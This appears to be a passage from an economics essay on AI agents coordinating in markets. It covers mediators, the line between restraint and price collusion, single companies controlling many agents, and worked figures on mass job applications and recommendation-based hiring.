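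Experiments suggest that mediation can work with little authority. Ezaki and colleagues used a very simple form of it when they gave random numbers to agents choosing between two servers. When each agent in a group saw a different number, 9 of 24 groups using the model Sol and 13 of 24 using Gemini completed the maximum of eight jobs. When all the agents in a group saw the same number, no Sol groups and only one Gemini group did. In the shared computing budget that Paliskara and colleagues studied, teams of four and eight agents did better than a single coordinator once they had a team lead told to rank jobs by value, even when the lead could only give advice. Users can therefore keep their own agents and still get the benefits of coordination, though the advantage over a coordinator disappeared in the largest teams.

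### Useful restraint and collusion

Suppose a mediator gets two kettle sellers to stop paying for advertisements that only draw customers from each other. The sellers save the money and their customers lose nothing. Then suppose the mediator recommends that both charge $30 for a kettle that costs them $20. All the extra profit comes from customers who would have paid close to $20 if the sellers had competed on price.

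The sellers cooperate and gain in both cases. The second agreement is harmful collusion because customers lose something the competition was giving them. Heath's test for healthy competition therefore also works for agreements to compete less, provided one counts the effects on everyone outside the agreement. Madmon and Tennenholtz similarly suggest that a mediator's designers should include affected outsiders in their models.

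Real agreements about advertising are harder to classify, because advertisements also tell people about better kettles. Once competitors' agents regularly take advice from one mediator, it can move from advertising to prices with just one more recommendation. A mediator that works only for sellers has a strong incentive to make that recommendation. Customers would need a say in who runs the mediator, or at least a regulator that can read its recommendations.

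### One company behind many agents

Most of the literature on restraint is about human managers, who each decide separately. Endörfer and Larue argue that Heath's rules help mainly when people are willing to behave well but have never heard of the rules, and do little when people are unwilling or cannot know what to do. AI changes this because an AI company can give millions of copies the same policy in one update. Ignorance of the policy is then no longer a problem, and the unwilling parties who matter most are a few companies instead of millions of traders.

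However, the policy has to work when many copies follow it at once. In the road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, the same warning led nearly all the agents to take the same road. "Avoid the busiest employers" could fail in the same way if every copy followed it, because they might all choose the same quiet ones. A good policy would have copies make different choices, or assign those choices directly.

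AI agents may also know more than the factory manager. A company whose agents serve a million clients can see how often each kind of request gets a reply and compare cities where its agents behave differently. That should make it good at measuring queues and crowding. But it still won't learn how much people value a clean river when they have reasons to exaggerate, and it has an incentive to conclude that its clients do little harm.

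A single company may even supply both sides of a deal. Law firms generally may not act for both sides in a dispute, but one company's models can write job applications and also screen them for employers. Such a company is well placed to see how mass applications harm everybody, but its income may depend on them. If it charges 10 cents to write an application and 10 cents to read one, it earns 20 cents from a client who sends one application and $2 from a client who sends ten.

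These facts make it doubtful that companies should write restraint policies alone. Bennett (2022), in *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy*, argues that Heath's approach leaves managers wide discretion to decide what it requires, and that they should seek democratic guidance when they decide. His argument is much more pressing for a company whose policy binds a million agents, because nobody voted for such a policy, yet it affects outsiders much as a law does.

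### Mass applications under each response

In the recruiting example, each applicant could expect 0.20 offers when all applied only to their best match, and 0.038 when every agent also applied to nine poor matches. An offer is worth $10,000 to an applicant.

A limit of one application per job-seeker would end the flood while leaving the agents fully loyal. But if ten job boards each allow one application, an agent can still send ten. A strict limit would also hurt employers who get too few applicants. Horton and Vasserman point out in *Job-Seekers Send Too Many Applications* that applicants ignore both the costs their applications impose on others and the employer's gain from a good match, so in principle there can be too many applications or too few.

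A softer rule can allow for this. Horton, Vasserman and Watt, in *Reducing congestion in labor markets*, report a field experiment in which an online labour market limited the number of applicants to some jobs but let employers lift the limit with one click. They found that some jobs had been getting far too many applications and that the limit improved matters. Employers who want more applicants can still get them, and the applicants' agents don't have to judge which employers those are.

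Suppose there is no rule, and one agent sends a single application while all the others send ten. Its client's expected offers fall from 0.038 to 0.02, a loss of $180. Each of the nine recruiters it leaves alone has slightly more time for the other applications, which are on average better matches than the ones it didn't send. The other applicants together gain about 0.034 offers, worth roughly $340, so the agent's restraint does more good than harm even if no other agent does the same. The agent also needs little information to decide when to hold back. When recruiters are overloaded, an application helps applicants as a group only if it is more likely to succeed than the average one the recruiters are reading, and a company with many clients can estimate both chances from its records.

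The client would rather have the $180. The next table shows how many offers applicants can expect as more of them use agents that apply only to the best match.

| Applicants with restrained agents | Share of applications read | Offers with a restrained agent | Offers with an unrestrained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | – | 0.038 |
| Half | 18% | 0.036 | 0.069 |
| 90% | 53% | 0.105 | 0.200 |
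| All | 100% | 0.200 | – |

If one company serves slightly more than half of all applicants, restraining every copy of its agent makes its clients as a group better off than they were in the flood. With 90% of the market, the restraint nearly triples their offers. Yet each client could almost double their chances by switching to an unrestrained agent. If enough of them do, the company's share drops below half and its remaining clients are worse off than if it had never restrained its agents.

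Job seekers cannot coordinate their applications on their own, so some vacancies may get too many and others too few, as Fradkin, Horton and Bhole note. A mediator could deal with this by suggesting an employer to each applicant. The same researchers tested a mild remedy in experiments on a large online job platform, reported in *Competition avoidance vs. herding in job search* (2026). Showing people how many others had already applied to a vacancy steered them toward vacancies with few applicants, but it also increased the total number of applications.

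A recommendation would not be enough either, because an agent could still nearly double its client's chances by sending extra applications while everyone else followed the mediator. That changes if recruiters read the recommended applications first. Each recruiter receives 100 of them, which is all it has time to read, so extra applications go unread and a loyal agent has no reason to send them. No law needs to force recruiters to do this, because 100 recommended applications lead to 20 offers, compared with 3.8 from 100 random ones from the flood.

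For hiring, this looks better than relying on restraint and adapts to each vacancy more easily than a fixed limit, but it gives the mediator a great deal of power. If the mediator sold its recommendations, employers would see the applicants who paid most instead of the best matches. If it misjudged someone, no recruiter would read that person's application. Reserving ten of each recruiter's hundred readings for outsiders would hardly help, because every agent would then send nine extra applications, and 900 applications would compete for the ten places. Anyone the mediator misjudged would need a way to challenge its decision.
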